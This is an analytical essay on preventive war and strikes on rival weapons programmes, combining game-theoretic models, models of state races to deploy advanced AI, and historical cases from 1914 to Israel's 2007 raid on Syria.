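A threatener may know that a rival has a programme but not how far it has got. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe modelled this situation in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). In their model, the rival must clear two technical hurdles to get a weapon, and the time it takes to clear each is random. The watching state learns at once if the rival has a finished weapon, but gets only occasional news of its progress before then.

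With no deal in place, the rival in this model always keeps building. If the watcher would be willing to attack a programme it knew had cleared the first hurdle, it tolerates the programme at first but attacks if it learns that the rival has cleared that hurdle. It may also attack after enough periods in a row without any news.

The effect of silence depends on which hurdle is harder. For two programmes, the table uses Bas and Coe's formula to show how strongly the watcher should believe that the rival has already cleared the first hurdle.

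| Years without news | First hurdle 40% a year, second 20% | First hurdle 20% a year, second 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 13% |
| 2 | 55% | 21% |
| 3 | 69% | 26% |
| 5 | 84% | 31% |
| 10 | 96% | 36% |

A watcher that attacks once it is more than half sure would strike the first programme after two silent years but would never strike the second on silence alone. When the second hurdle is hard, the rival could easily be stuck there, one step from success. When the second hurdle is easy, a rival that had passed the first would probably have a weapon by now, so the lack of one suggests it is still stuck at the first.

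Some of these attacks will be mistakes, made by watchers who are right that a rival wants the weapon but wrong about how close it is. Other watchers will wait and be surprised by a finished weapon. Bas and Coe conclude that chance largely determines the outcome, because it depends heavily on when the programme advances and when the watcher finds out. One government may therefore be bombed while another with an identical programme and equal determination acquires the weapon.

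Bas and Coe also conclude, in the abstract of *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, that slowing a nuclear programme or monitoring it better may encourage proliferation. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* explains why better monitoring could have this effect. A state with good intelligence is more likely to catch an advanced programme, but also more likely to see when a programme has made little progress. In the second case, the state may relax and give its rival time to succeed.

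Their data loosely fit the idea of a countdown. According to Chicago Policy Review, preventive attacks occurred in about 6% of peacetime cases in which estimates put the programme's success less than four years away, and in 1.9% of the others. Governments were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack in the near cases. Some of that gap may reflect reverse causation, since a government already thinking of an attack will study the programme harder and may be quicker to call it advanced. No attack occurred in about 94% of the near cases, so a closing window is clearly not enough on its own to cause one.

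### Strike now or wait

A threatener that waits may learn that it doesn't need to strike, but it may also miss its chance. Suppose again that the threatener would lose 100 if the rival succeeded and 20 by striking, and that a strike now would work with probability 0.8. It can strike only once, either now or one period later. The rival has a 5% chance of finishing during that period. If it doesn't finish, there is a 30% chance that the programme proves harmless, for instance because the design doesn't work. If the programme still looks dangerous, the threatener strikes then.

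A programme that nobody stops has an expected cost of 5 for the chance that it finishes early, plus 66.5 (0.95 × 0.7 × 100) for the chance that it turns out dangerous later. The total is 71.5. A strike now fails 20% of the time, so its expected cost is

20 + 0.2 × 71.5 = 34.3.

If a later strike would also work with probability 0.8, waiting costs

5 + 0.665 × (20 + 0.2 × 100) = 31.6,

so the threatener should wait. If the later strike would work with probability 0.7, waiting costs

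5 + 0.665 × (20 + 0.3 × 100) = 38.25,

and the threatener should strike now. The switch comes at a probability of about 0.76.

A fall of four percentage points in the strike's effectiveness is enough because waiting had only a small advantage. If the threatener waits, there is a 28.5% chance that the programme proves harmless and it avoids the loss of 20 from striking, which is worth 5.7 on average. There is also a 5% chance that the rival finishes first, in which case the threatener loses 100 instead of the expected 40 from an immediate strike. This risk lowers the value of waiting by 3 on average, leaving a net benefit of 2.7. Each percentage point of lost effectiveness reduces that benefit by about 0.67, so four points use it up.

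The threatener's own losses from a strike also matter. If they would be 40, perhaps because the strike would start a small war, the threatener can wait as long as it expects effectiveness to stay above about 0.66. If they would be only 5, it should strike now even if a later strike would work just as well, because learning that the programme is harmless would spare it so little. Deniable sabotage that brings the threatener few losses may therefore be harder to restrain than bombing, although it looks less dangerous.

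No government knows these quantities to within four points. Intelligence officers who put the chance of a later strike working at 0.8 would think they broadly agreed with colleagues who put it at 0.7, yet the two estimates lead to opposite advice.

### What the target can do

The target can harden its sites, hide the work or sprint for the finish. In this example, each of these can bring the strike forward:

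| The target's move | Cost of striking now | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 31.6 |
| Hardening: a later strike works with probability 0.7 | 34.3 | 38.25 |
| Hiding: the chance of learning that the programme is harmless falls from 30% to 10% | 34.3 | 35.4 |
| Sprinting: the chance of finishing this period rises from 5% to 10% | 34.6 | 35.2 |
| A little of each: 0.78, 25% and 6% | 34.4 | 34.6 |

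Hiding has this effect even if it doesn't protect the programme at all. The programme is as likely to be harmless as before, but the threatener usually can't find that out. It would often strike later anyway, so it gains little by waiting. In practice a hidden site is also harder to hit, which would make waiting even less attractive.

Each move in the last row is too small to change the decision on its own. A target might bury one building, restrict visits to another and add a night shift, each for ordinary reasons, but together these moves could trigger an attack.

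Hardening its sites may leave the target worse off by its own standards. If it does nothing and the threatener waits, it has an 18% chance of ending up with the dangerous technology. Hardening would raise that to 25% if the threatener still waited, but it prompts the threatener to strike now, which lowers the chance to 14%. If the target knew the threatener's numbers, it could harden its sites only until a strike had a 77% chance of working. But it doesn't know them, and it has good reason to suspect that the threatener is exaggerating its readiness to attack.

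Hardening does protect a target once it is complete. If a strike would have less than a 20% chance of working, both now and later, the threatener does better never to strike, because striking would do it more harm than it could expect to prevent. The danger is greatest during construction, when the threatener can see that the target will soon be protected and can still strike before then. This gives the target a reason to build its shelters before it starts the programme, or at least before anyone is watching.

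### Why a promise to stop may fail

The target could also promise to stop. If the promise raised the threatener's estimate of the chance that the programme is harmless from 30% to 50%, the threatener would wait even if it thought a later strike had only a 70% chance of working. Its expected loss would be 30.5 from striking now and 28.75 from waiting.

But a target that intends to keep building has a strong incentive to make the same promise. Fearon showed that an announcement may convey nothing when a government loses nothing by making it, since the government will say whatever gets it the better deal. To be believed, the target has to do something it would not do if it intended to keep building, such as dismantling equipment that would take years to replace.

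A sincere promise can fail too, because the target's incentives may change once it is stronger. In Fearon's example, Russian leaders before 1914 might have wished to commit themselves not to endanger Austria-Hungary by pushing too hard in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia would have been drawn into a more aggressive policy, whatever it had first intended, because Austria would have had to put up with it. Fearon thought such a deal so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

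The target also has to trust the state making the threat not to demand more once it gives in. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. One of its main reasons was that it believed Stalin would use them to press for more. A state that gives up a weapons programme is in a similar position, because it surrenders what made its enemy willing to bargain.

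Fearon argued that a rising state may want to transfer or limit the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack, if it can do so reliably. He interpreted the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains, which reduced their incentive to attack it.

In separate work on deals to stop nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe found that a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would occur without one. Deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, and least likely in between. A late deal has to be more generous to the builder, even though it is backed by the threat of immediate conflict instead of sanctions. A government that expects the generous late offer will refuse the early one and keep building. A closing window can therefore give both the builder and the government threatening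 it a reason to let the programme continue.

*Hedging for Better Bets* gives a more hopeful account of promises. In its model, the declining state doesn't know whether the rising state's aims conflict with its own, so it hedges with limited containment short of war. This reduces what a hostile rising state could gain by pretending to be friendly, which makes friendly behaviour better evidence of friendly aims. The declining state can then avoid preventive war even when it expects a large shift in power. This result depends on a real possibility that the two states' goals are compatible, whereas in Fearon's model both states know that they want the same territory.

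### Models of the race to advanced AI

A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to AI. It argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. Most formal models of the AI race are instead about whether states will rush to build or deploy the technology.

The best developed of these is by Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first circulated in December 2025 and was revised the following May. "Preemption" in this model means deploying AGI before the rival does. Neither side can attack the other's project. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader gains its value V, and otherwise a catastrophe costs each side D. In the simplest version the side that comes second gets nothing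 if the system is safe, so the payoffs are

first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a government compares them. Suppose π is 0.5, V is 100, I is 10 and D is 200. Deploying first is worth −60 and coming second −100, so each side rushes to deploy a system it expects will leave it worse off. If D rises to 2,000, the payoffs become −960 and −1,000, but the gap is still 40 and both sides still rush. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that waits can expect to survive, so a more terrible war makes a first strike less attractive.

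The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one side waits, the other will deploy. Suppose instead that the rival might also wait, and that neither side loses anything if both do. With D at 200, a government then does better to deploy only if it thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to deploy. With D at 2,000, the threshold is 96%. The prospect of a bigger catastrophe therefore does restrain the race, unless each side is almost certain that the other will deploy.

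The assumption that both sides face the same risk and suffer equally also matters. Tan relaxes the first part by letting a government believe that its own system would be safer than its rival's. If it puts its own chance of safety at 50% and the rival's at 40%, its advantage from deploying first rises from 40 to 60 when D is 200, and to 240 when D is 2,000. The governments most frightened of a catastrophe then have the strongest reason to rush. By the same arithmetic, a government that thought its rival was more careful could have a strong reason to hold back, though few governments are likely to think so.

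Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while both sides are far from finishing, because each can see that it has time. Near the end, monitoring may intensify the race, because a state that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system of its own to avoid losing.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a more hopeful result, as Tan describes it. They began with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. When the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first, mutual restraint becomes stable, because each side holds back as long as it expects the other to.

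Tan attributes the difference to timing. Abraham and colleagues consider states that can still choose whether to race, while Tan assumes the race is under way and the rival will keep accelerating. The numbers above can produce both results. If the rival holds back, deploying is worth −60 and holding back is worth 0, so restraint is stable. If the rival is sure to deploy, deploying is still worth −60 but holding back is worth −100, so deploying is better. The disagreement is therefore largely about what each government can reasonably expect of the other.

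A short version of the "suicide region" argument from the Lowy Institute calls the hope that deterrence will save us a "comforting delusion". Tan's model supports the narrower claim that fear of a shared catastrophe may fail to deter. The model doesn't include sabotage, so it cannot show whether a threat of sabotage would deter. Adding sabotage could change the result. Suppose a government could sabotage its rival's deployment with a 0.8 probability of stopping it, and that doing so would lower the government's own payoff by 20 either way. With D at 200, sabotage would have an expected value of −40, which is better than deploying first. A government that would otherwise have rushed might attack instead, and so might its rival.

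The first game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), is a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China each choose once whether to cooperate or sabotage. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but sabotage is the better choice for each side whatever the other does, so both sabotage. That result follows from the assumed payoffs. If a government expected sabotage to do it more harm than good, perhaps because of retaliation, the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

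Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes and destabilising "wonder weapons" that might come from AGI breakthroughs, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The effect of repeated play is surprising, since players who will meet again can usually punish cheating. But Fearon had pointed out that this doesn't help if being cheated once may eliminate a player, leaving it no later round in which to retaliate.

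In Root's last extension, the risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation build up over time, which could create conditions for cooperation to limit the technology's spread. A shared danger can favour restraint here, as in Abraham and colleagues' model, because a government's own restraint still reduces the danger. In Tan's basic game, a government's restraint doesn't reduce the danger because the rival will deploy anyway.

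## Crises in which striking first seemed to pay

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three preemptive wars among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 in a standard dataset. They were the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. He counted a war as preemptive only if the attacker struck mainly because it expected its enemy to attack soon. If mutual fear often turned a first-strike advantage into an attack, there should be many more such wars.

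Even these three cases are disputed. Richard Betts (2003), in *Striking First: A History of Thankfully Lost Opportunities*, repeats the list but thinks only Israel's attack in 1967 was clearly right. China feared that the American forces advancing towards its border would keep going, but Betts thinks they would almost certainly have stopped. Historians still argue over whether fear of an imminent attack was the main cause of the First World War.

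Reiter thought preemptive wars were rare partly because striking first does political harm, such as the loss of allies or support at home. Betts stresses that a government watching its rival mobilise can rarely tell whether the rival is planning an attack or is frightened itself. Both explanations fit the F/S threshold, because political harm raises F and doubt about the rival's intentions keeps p low. If F is 40 and S is 100, the prospect of also losing an ally whose help is worth 30 would raise the threshold from 40% to 70%.

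Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, estimated that 29% of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 were preemptive or preventive, which seems at first to contradict Reiter's earlier count. Lindley relied on datasets that record which side attacked first and which side wanted to change the status quo, rather than studying each attacker's motives. He assumed that a state satisfied with the status quo must have acted out of fear if it attacked a dissatisfied one. That gave 15 wars, or 19%. Another 11 were ambiguous, and he judged from the relative power of the two sides that about eight of them were also preemptive or preventive.

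This method produces some odd results. For example, it counts the Vietnam War as preemptive or preventive, and Lindley left it in because he did not want to edit the data by hand. The datasets also don't show how soon the attacker expected trouble, so he could not separate preemption from prevention. Most of his 23 wars may be preventive, in which case he and Reiter hardly disagree.

Lindley's figures also suggest that attacking out of fear often went badly. The attackers in his 15 clearest cases won 47% of the time, compared with 66% for dissatisfied states that attacked satisfied ones. But the frightened attackers were weaker, with an average of 45% of the two sides' combined power, compared with 70% for the dissatisfied states, so they might have done just as badly, or worse, by waiting.

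### Mobilisation in July 1914

In July 1914 Austria-Hungary, with German support, threatened Serbia after the assassination of the heir to the Austrian throne. Russia backed Serbia, and France backed Russia. The governments of all the great powers already feared that a major war was inevitable before long, according to *July Crisis 1914*, an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

Germany could mobilise faster than Russia, so it planned to send most of its army west, defeat France before Russia was ready, and then turn east. Each day that Russia prepared while Germany waited shortened that head start. Russia therefore had a reason to begin early and in secret, and on 24 and 25 July 1914 its government decided on extensive preparations short of mobilisation. German intelligence detected them. On 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, warned that Germany's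 military position was worsening daily.

Van Evera (1984) blamed a "cult of the offensive" for making the July 1914 crisis uncontrollable. Soldiers and civilians across Europe believed that the attacker had the advantage, so they thought it dangerous to let an enemy move first. The first-strike advantage they feared was largely imaginary, since defenders with trenches and machine guns stopped one offensive after another in the First World War.

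Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) debate in *New Light on 1914?* whether military timetables dragged unwilling statesmen into war, as a popular version of this story claims. The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that they did. He argues that Russian leaders knew their preparations might provoke Germany, since they would otherwise have had no need to hide them.

Trachtenberg also points out that military measures made governments take diplomacy seriously, because they carried the threat of war. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had thought Russia was bluffing. On 29 July he learned that it had ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary, and at three the next morning he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated settlement. Trachtenberg accepts that Russia cut this diplomacy short when it ordered general mobilisation later that day, which left no time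 for a settlement.

Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg, argues that German leaders wanted a continental war while they could still win it, and preferred it even to a local war that punished Serbia. If so, the exact order of the mobilisations would matter little. Stephen Schuker takes a similar view, and adds that Germany had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. If they are right, the war was mainly preventive for Germany, and Reiter's list of preemptive wars shrinks to two.

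Both sides had political reasons not to strike first. The French president, Raymond Poincaré, kept his troops ten kilometres behind the border so that no accidental clash could make France look like the aggressor, according to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*. He wanted to keep the French public united and win British support. Germany's civilian leaders preferred Russia to mobilise first so that they could present the war to their own people as defensive.

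Germany's concern about looking like the aggressor delayed its attack by only a few days. Russia's mobilisation made war look more likely and gave Germany an excuse that reduced the political damage from attacking. A rival's preparations can therefore both raise p and lower F. A government that counts on its enemy's fear of looking like the aggressor may lose that protection as soon as it starts to arm.

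### Israel and Egypt in 1967

In May 1967 Egypt moved its army into the Sinai, sent away United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Strait of Tiran, Israel's route to the Red Sea. Israel, whose borders left it little room to retreat, called up its reserves. Both sides' aircraft were exposed on the ground, so whoever struck first could expect to win control of the air.

Israel's mobilisation limited how long it could wait. It could match the Arab armies only by taking reservists out of the civilian economy, and Betts notes that it could not keep them mobilised for long without risking economic collapse. Egypt could wait as the strain grew, and Israel would be exposed if it sent the reservists home.

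The Israeli government still held back for about two weeks, partly because President Lyndon Johnson had warned that Israel would not be alone unless it decided to go alone. Israel attacked on 5 June and destroyed most of Egypt's air force within hours.

On 2 June 1967, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, told his commanders that Israel would probably attack within days, but he refused to strike first, although his air force commander objected. He feared that starting the war would lose Egypt diplomatic support and might bring in the United States. He seems to have badly underestimated how much damage the first blow would do. Israel's government also worried about looking like the aggressor, but it gave this less weight than Nasser did, and its first strike destroyed Egypt's air force.

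It is less clear that Egypt was about to attack. Menachem Begin, who was in the Israeli cabinet in 1967, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove Nasser was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack him. Even the standard example of preemption may have been a response to an attack that was not coming. But Israel could not have been sure of this, and waiting might have been disastrous if Egypt did attack.

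On 6 October 1973, Israel again had to decide whether to strike first, after its leaders learned that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff wanted to strike from the air. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, because she feared that the United States would withhold help if Israel appeared to have started the war. Since she did not doubt that the attack was coming, she must have thought that risking American help was worse than giving up the entire military advantage of striking first. The territory Israel had captured in 1967 made it easier to wait, because an attack in Sinai no longer immediately threatened Israeli cities.

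### The missiles in Cuba

In October 1962 American reconnaissance aircraft photographed sites in Cuba where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles that could reach much of the United States. President John F. Kennedy's advisers were worried about a deadline, although they did not think a Soviet attack was imminent. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, argued on the first day that any air strike had to come before the missiles became operational, because after that Soviet forces might launch some of them in reply.

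The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, favoured a surprise air strike. Kennedy was at first inclined to order one, but he chose a naval blockade instead. The general who would have commanded the strike told him that it would destroy at most 90% of the known missiles. Two or three of the roughly two dozen launchers might still be able to fire, as might any undiscovered ones. Kennedy also feared that the Soviet Union would retaliate against West Berlin. His brother Robert, the attorney general, compared a surprise attack on a small country to Pearl Harbor, and others worried about how the allies would react.

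The blockade could not stop work on the missiles already in Cuba, and by 27 October most of the launchers appeared to be ready. By McNamara's reasoning it was now too late to strike, but that day the Joint Chiefs recommended bombing within two days, followed by an invasion. A government may therefore be under as much pressure to attack after its deadline for a strike has passed, when the target is more dangerous.

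Kennedy partly backed down. He publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey, which were the same exposed type that Wohlstetter had warned about. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed the next day to withdraw his missiles. These concessions may have prevented a war.

The strike's supporters did not know how dangerous it would be. The Soviet Union had about 40,000 troops in Cuba, roughly four times the American estimate, and dozens of short-range nuclear weapons that American intelligence had largely missed. Soviet forces might have used those weapons against an invasion force as it landed. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft without Moscow's approval, and Kennedy decided not to retaliate at once. A different president might well have followed the plan to bomb the site that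 fired.

The deadline may have mattered less than it seemed. NDU Press (2016), the publisher of the US National Defense University, raises the possibility that Kennedy exaggerated the threat from the missiles. McNamara doubted that they changed the military balance much, since the Soviet Union could already hit American cities and the United States had many times more warheads. But Kennedy had publicly warned against such missiles, and accepting them would have hurt him politically, so he had reasons to act apart from the military balance.

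### The Able Archer scare

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which headquarters staff practised procedures for using nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were very poor. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack since 1981, and the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet leaders thought the missiles could reach their command centres within minutes, leaving them little time to decide whether to retaliate.

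Soviet planners had long seen an advantage in striking first if they were sure that NATO was about to launch. During Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983, Soviet forces put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the general who ran American air force intelligence in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert in response. The exercise ended on schedule and the Soviet forces stood down.

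Specialists disagree about how close NATO's 1983 exercise Able Archer came to causing a war. An American intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent conflict. A 1990 review for the president's intelligence advisers criticised that conclusion, and concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) uses records from the former Soviet bloc to argue that officials there followed the exercise closely and understood that it was an exercise.

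If Miles is right that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack, we can learn little from Able Archer about how governments behave when they fear one. If the 1990 review is right, Moscow was seriously alarmed and still waited, which suggests that fear alone need not lead to a strike. But Perroots's decision not to match the Soviet alert would then matter a great deal, because an American alert could have seemed to confirm Soviet fears. He made that decision without knowing how frightened the Soviet side might be.

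### What a short list of preemptive wars can show

Three of the 67 wars, or about 4%, were preemptive. This figure does not measure how often a crisis becomes a war when both sides could gain by striking first. If governments have faced only six such crises since 1816, half ended in a preemptive attack, but if they have faced 300, only 1% did. There is no agreed list of these crises, partly because it would depend on what leaders privately believed.

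Leaders may also avoid these crises because they are so dangerous. If governments back down early, protect their forces or keep their troops away from a border, the small number of preemptive wars partly reflects those precautions and does not show that governments could safely abandon them.

Luck is hard to rule out with so few cases. If ten crises each had a 10% chance of ending in an attack, all ten would pass peacefully about 35% of the time. Even with a 25% chance in each, all ten would pass peacefully about 6% of the time. The Cold War had only a handful of serious nuclear crises, so they could all have ended peacefully even if each carried a risk that few people would knowingly accept.

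These crises are evidence against the idea that a first-strike advantage usually leads to war. Kennedy, Meir and Nasser all had advisers who wanted to strike first, and all three refused. But leaders who fear looking like the aggressor would have less reason to hold back from sabotage they could deny. Sabotage that killed few people would also be missing from Reiter's and Lindley's counts, because the datasets they used include only conflicts with about a thousand or more battle deaths.

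## Attacks on rivals' weapons programmes

Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, far too few deaths for the raid to count as a war in a dataset. To study what happens when governments attack an unfinished technology, researchers have had to count individual raids and plans for raids that were later dropped. Nuclear programmes provide the longest record. They take years, often depend on a few large plants, and end in a weapon that may make the builder too dangerous to attack.

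### Who gets attacked

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. In a later survey, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counted more than a dozen such attacks since 1941 on states that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars that had started for other reasons. For example, the Allies repeatedly attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. Outside wars, governments have bombed nuclear facilities only a handful of times.

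States have considered attacking rivals' weapons programmes more often than they have done it. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's main nuclear facility during the 1967 crisis. In the 1970s the Soviet Union detected what looked like preparations for a South African nuclear test and asked the United States to help it attack. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute.

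Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack a rival's nuclear programme, or consider attacking it, if the two had a history of violent conflict, the rival's government was highly autocratic, or their foreign policies diverged. Israel left Algeria's nuclear plants alone because the two countries had never fought a major war, even though Algeria was hostile to Israel and may have wanted a bomb. Every attack actually carried out on a state without nuclear weapons was against a non-democracy. But Pakistan considered attacking India, and Egypt planned to attack Israel, so democracy may give little protection to a state with bitter enemies.

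Their statistics showed no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held states back. This is surprising, because officials who rejected a strike often gave those reasons. Indian officials, for example, worried that the world would condemn them for bombing Kahuta. These risks may matter mainly in the final decision to attack. A government has to be badly frightened before it plans a raid, and it may weigh the risks carefully only once it has a plan. Too few attacks have been carried out for statistics to show much about that final decision, so the individual cases are more useful.

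### The Soviet Union, China and North Korea

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb. General Groves, who had run the project that built it, wrote soon after the war that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any untrusted country's capacity to make such weapons before that country became a threat. President Harry Truman never adopted this as policy. In 1947 the United States had only about a dozen bombs and did not know where the main Soviet nuclear plants were. The Soviet army could also have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe.

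American intelligence also misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date was mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came the following month. A president who had planned to strike in the last year before the expected date would have been three years too late. Calls for a preventive attack continued after the test, and in June 1950 the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, publicly ruled one out.

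President Kennedy was deeply worried by the prospect of a Chinese bomb, and his government considered attacking China's nuclear programme. Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified records to reconstruct the options in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. These included sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland and using small nuclear weapons against Chinese plants. American officials discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials, according to the National Security Archive (2001). In July 1963 Kennedy also had his envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about stopping the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. Historians disagree over whether Kennedy had a joint military strike in mind.

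A State Department study that October questioned whether a Chinese bomb would matter enough to justify an attack. It concluded that the bomb would help China deter attacks on its territory but would leave the United States with much the same military problems in Asia, such as border clashes and support for revolutionaries. Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favourably, and *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017) gives it much of the credit for the decision not to strike. It may deserve less, since President Johnson was also facing an election and did not want a war with China. In September 1964 he and his advisers decided to let China test rather than attack it unprovoked.

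In the strike-or-wait example, the study lowered the harm the United States expected from the rival's success. If that harm falls from 100 to 30, a strike that would itself cause harm of 20 and has an 80% chance of working is worth making only if the government is more than 83% sure of the danger, up from 25%.

In September 1964, China's leaders considered postponing their first nuclear test until they had built a second set of nuclear plants deep in the interior, where an enemy would find them harder to hit. Mao Zedong chose to go ahead, reasoning that a weapon meant to frighten others should be tested early. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

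The third case involved North Korea, a much weaker country. In 1993 international inspectors found irregularities at its nuclear plants, and it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the spring of 1994 it began unloading fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods held enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. Once they had cooled and been taken for reprocessing, an air strike would no longer be certain to destroy the plutonium. William Perry, the defense secretary, later said that the United States had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the programme. But North Korea had thousands of guns within range of Seoul, and American commanders expected a war to kill or wound about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first 90 days.

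North Korea then agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for two modern reactors and supplies of fuel oil. The freeze lasted about eight years, probably longer than a raid would have delayed the programme. We can't tell how much the threat contributed, because the threat and the offer came at the same time. North Korea also began working secretly on uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

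### Osirak

France supplied Iraq's Osirak research reactor for peaceful purposes, but Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. Israel pressed France to stop helping, and when diplomacy failed it turned to sabotage and assassination, according to HuffPost's *The Bombing of Osirak*. Iranian aircraft also bombed the reactor in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, but did little damage. None of this persuaded Iraq to stop. However, Israel had aimed most of its pressure at Iraq's suppliers, so the case is weak evidence of whether an explicit threat to bomb would have worked.

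Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, faced a deadline for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor. Israel expected it to start up within months, and an attack after that could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981.

How much the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor. Begin said that Saddam Hussein would have built "three, four, five bombs". But according to a 2005 study by Dan Reiter, summarised in Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012), the reactor was badly designed for making plutonium, French technicians worked there, and inspectors visited regularly. Even if Iraq had evaded them all, it would have needed several years, perhaps until well into the 1990s, to make enough plutonium for one bomb. It had also not started designing a bomb.

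After the raid Iraq secretly switched to enriching uranium. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to show that the attack forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but also led it to start a covert weapons programme. That programme was grossly inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was close to building a nuclear weapon. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000 after the raid. He is a disputed witness, but other evidence also points to a much larger effort.

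Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam would have wanted a bomb anyway, and that the raid took away a reactor he could have exploited later. Captured Iraqi records partly support them. In the late 1970s he was already telling his officials that Arab states needed nuclear weapons to fight a long conventional war against Israel. But a leader can want a weapon for years without funding a serious attempt to build one. Braut-Hegghammer's finding is about when Iraq made that attempt, so the records of Saddam's wishes do not contradict it.

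The raid may have delayed an Iraqi bomb by five years or more if Begin was right about the reactor, but it may have brought Iraq within reach of a bomb sooner if Reiter was right. Reiter's estimate seems better founded, given the inspections and the reactor's design, although Israel could not be sure in 1981 that the inspections would continue.

Secrecy helped protect the new programme. During the Gulf War of 1991, American aircraft heavily damaged some Iraqi nuclear plants but missed others, partly because the United States did not know that they existed or where they were. Inspectors found and dismantled much of the programme only after Iraq had lost the war and had to let them in. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a raid can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security, as happened with Iraq in the 1980s.

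### A secret reactor in Syria

Israel's 2007 attack on Syria went much better. North Korea was helping Syria build a reactor in the desert at al-Kibar, and Israel discovered it shortly before it was finished. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused, because he expected "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without warning. Israel destroyed the reactor on its own that September.

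Nobody had threatened to attack the reactor because Syria had hidden it, so the case does not test deterrence. A threat would have revealed that Israel had found the reactor. Syria might then have invited in foreign journalists, moved equipment or placed air defences around the site. A government that has found a secret and vulnerable target may therefore prefer to strike without threatening first.

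Syria did not retaliate. Israel stayed silent about the raid for years, which let President Bashar al-Assad pretend that nothing important had happened. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to stop inspectors from learning what had stood there. As far as anyone knows, it never rebuilt the reactor, probably in part because civil war broke out less than four years after the raid.

In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) studied 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007 and found that those made in peacetime delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks did worse, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important plants were. The attacks that succeeded came long before the target was close to having a weapon. At that stage a programme is small and easy to wreck, as in Iraq and Syria, which each depended on a single plant when Israel attacked. But an early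 attacker also has the weakest evidence of danger and the weakest legal case.

### Stuxnet and the zone of immunity

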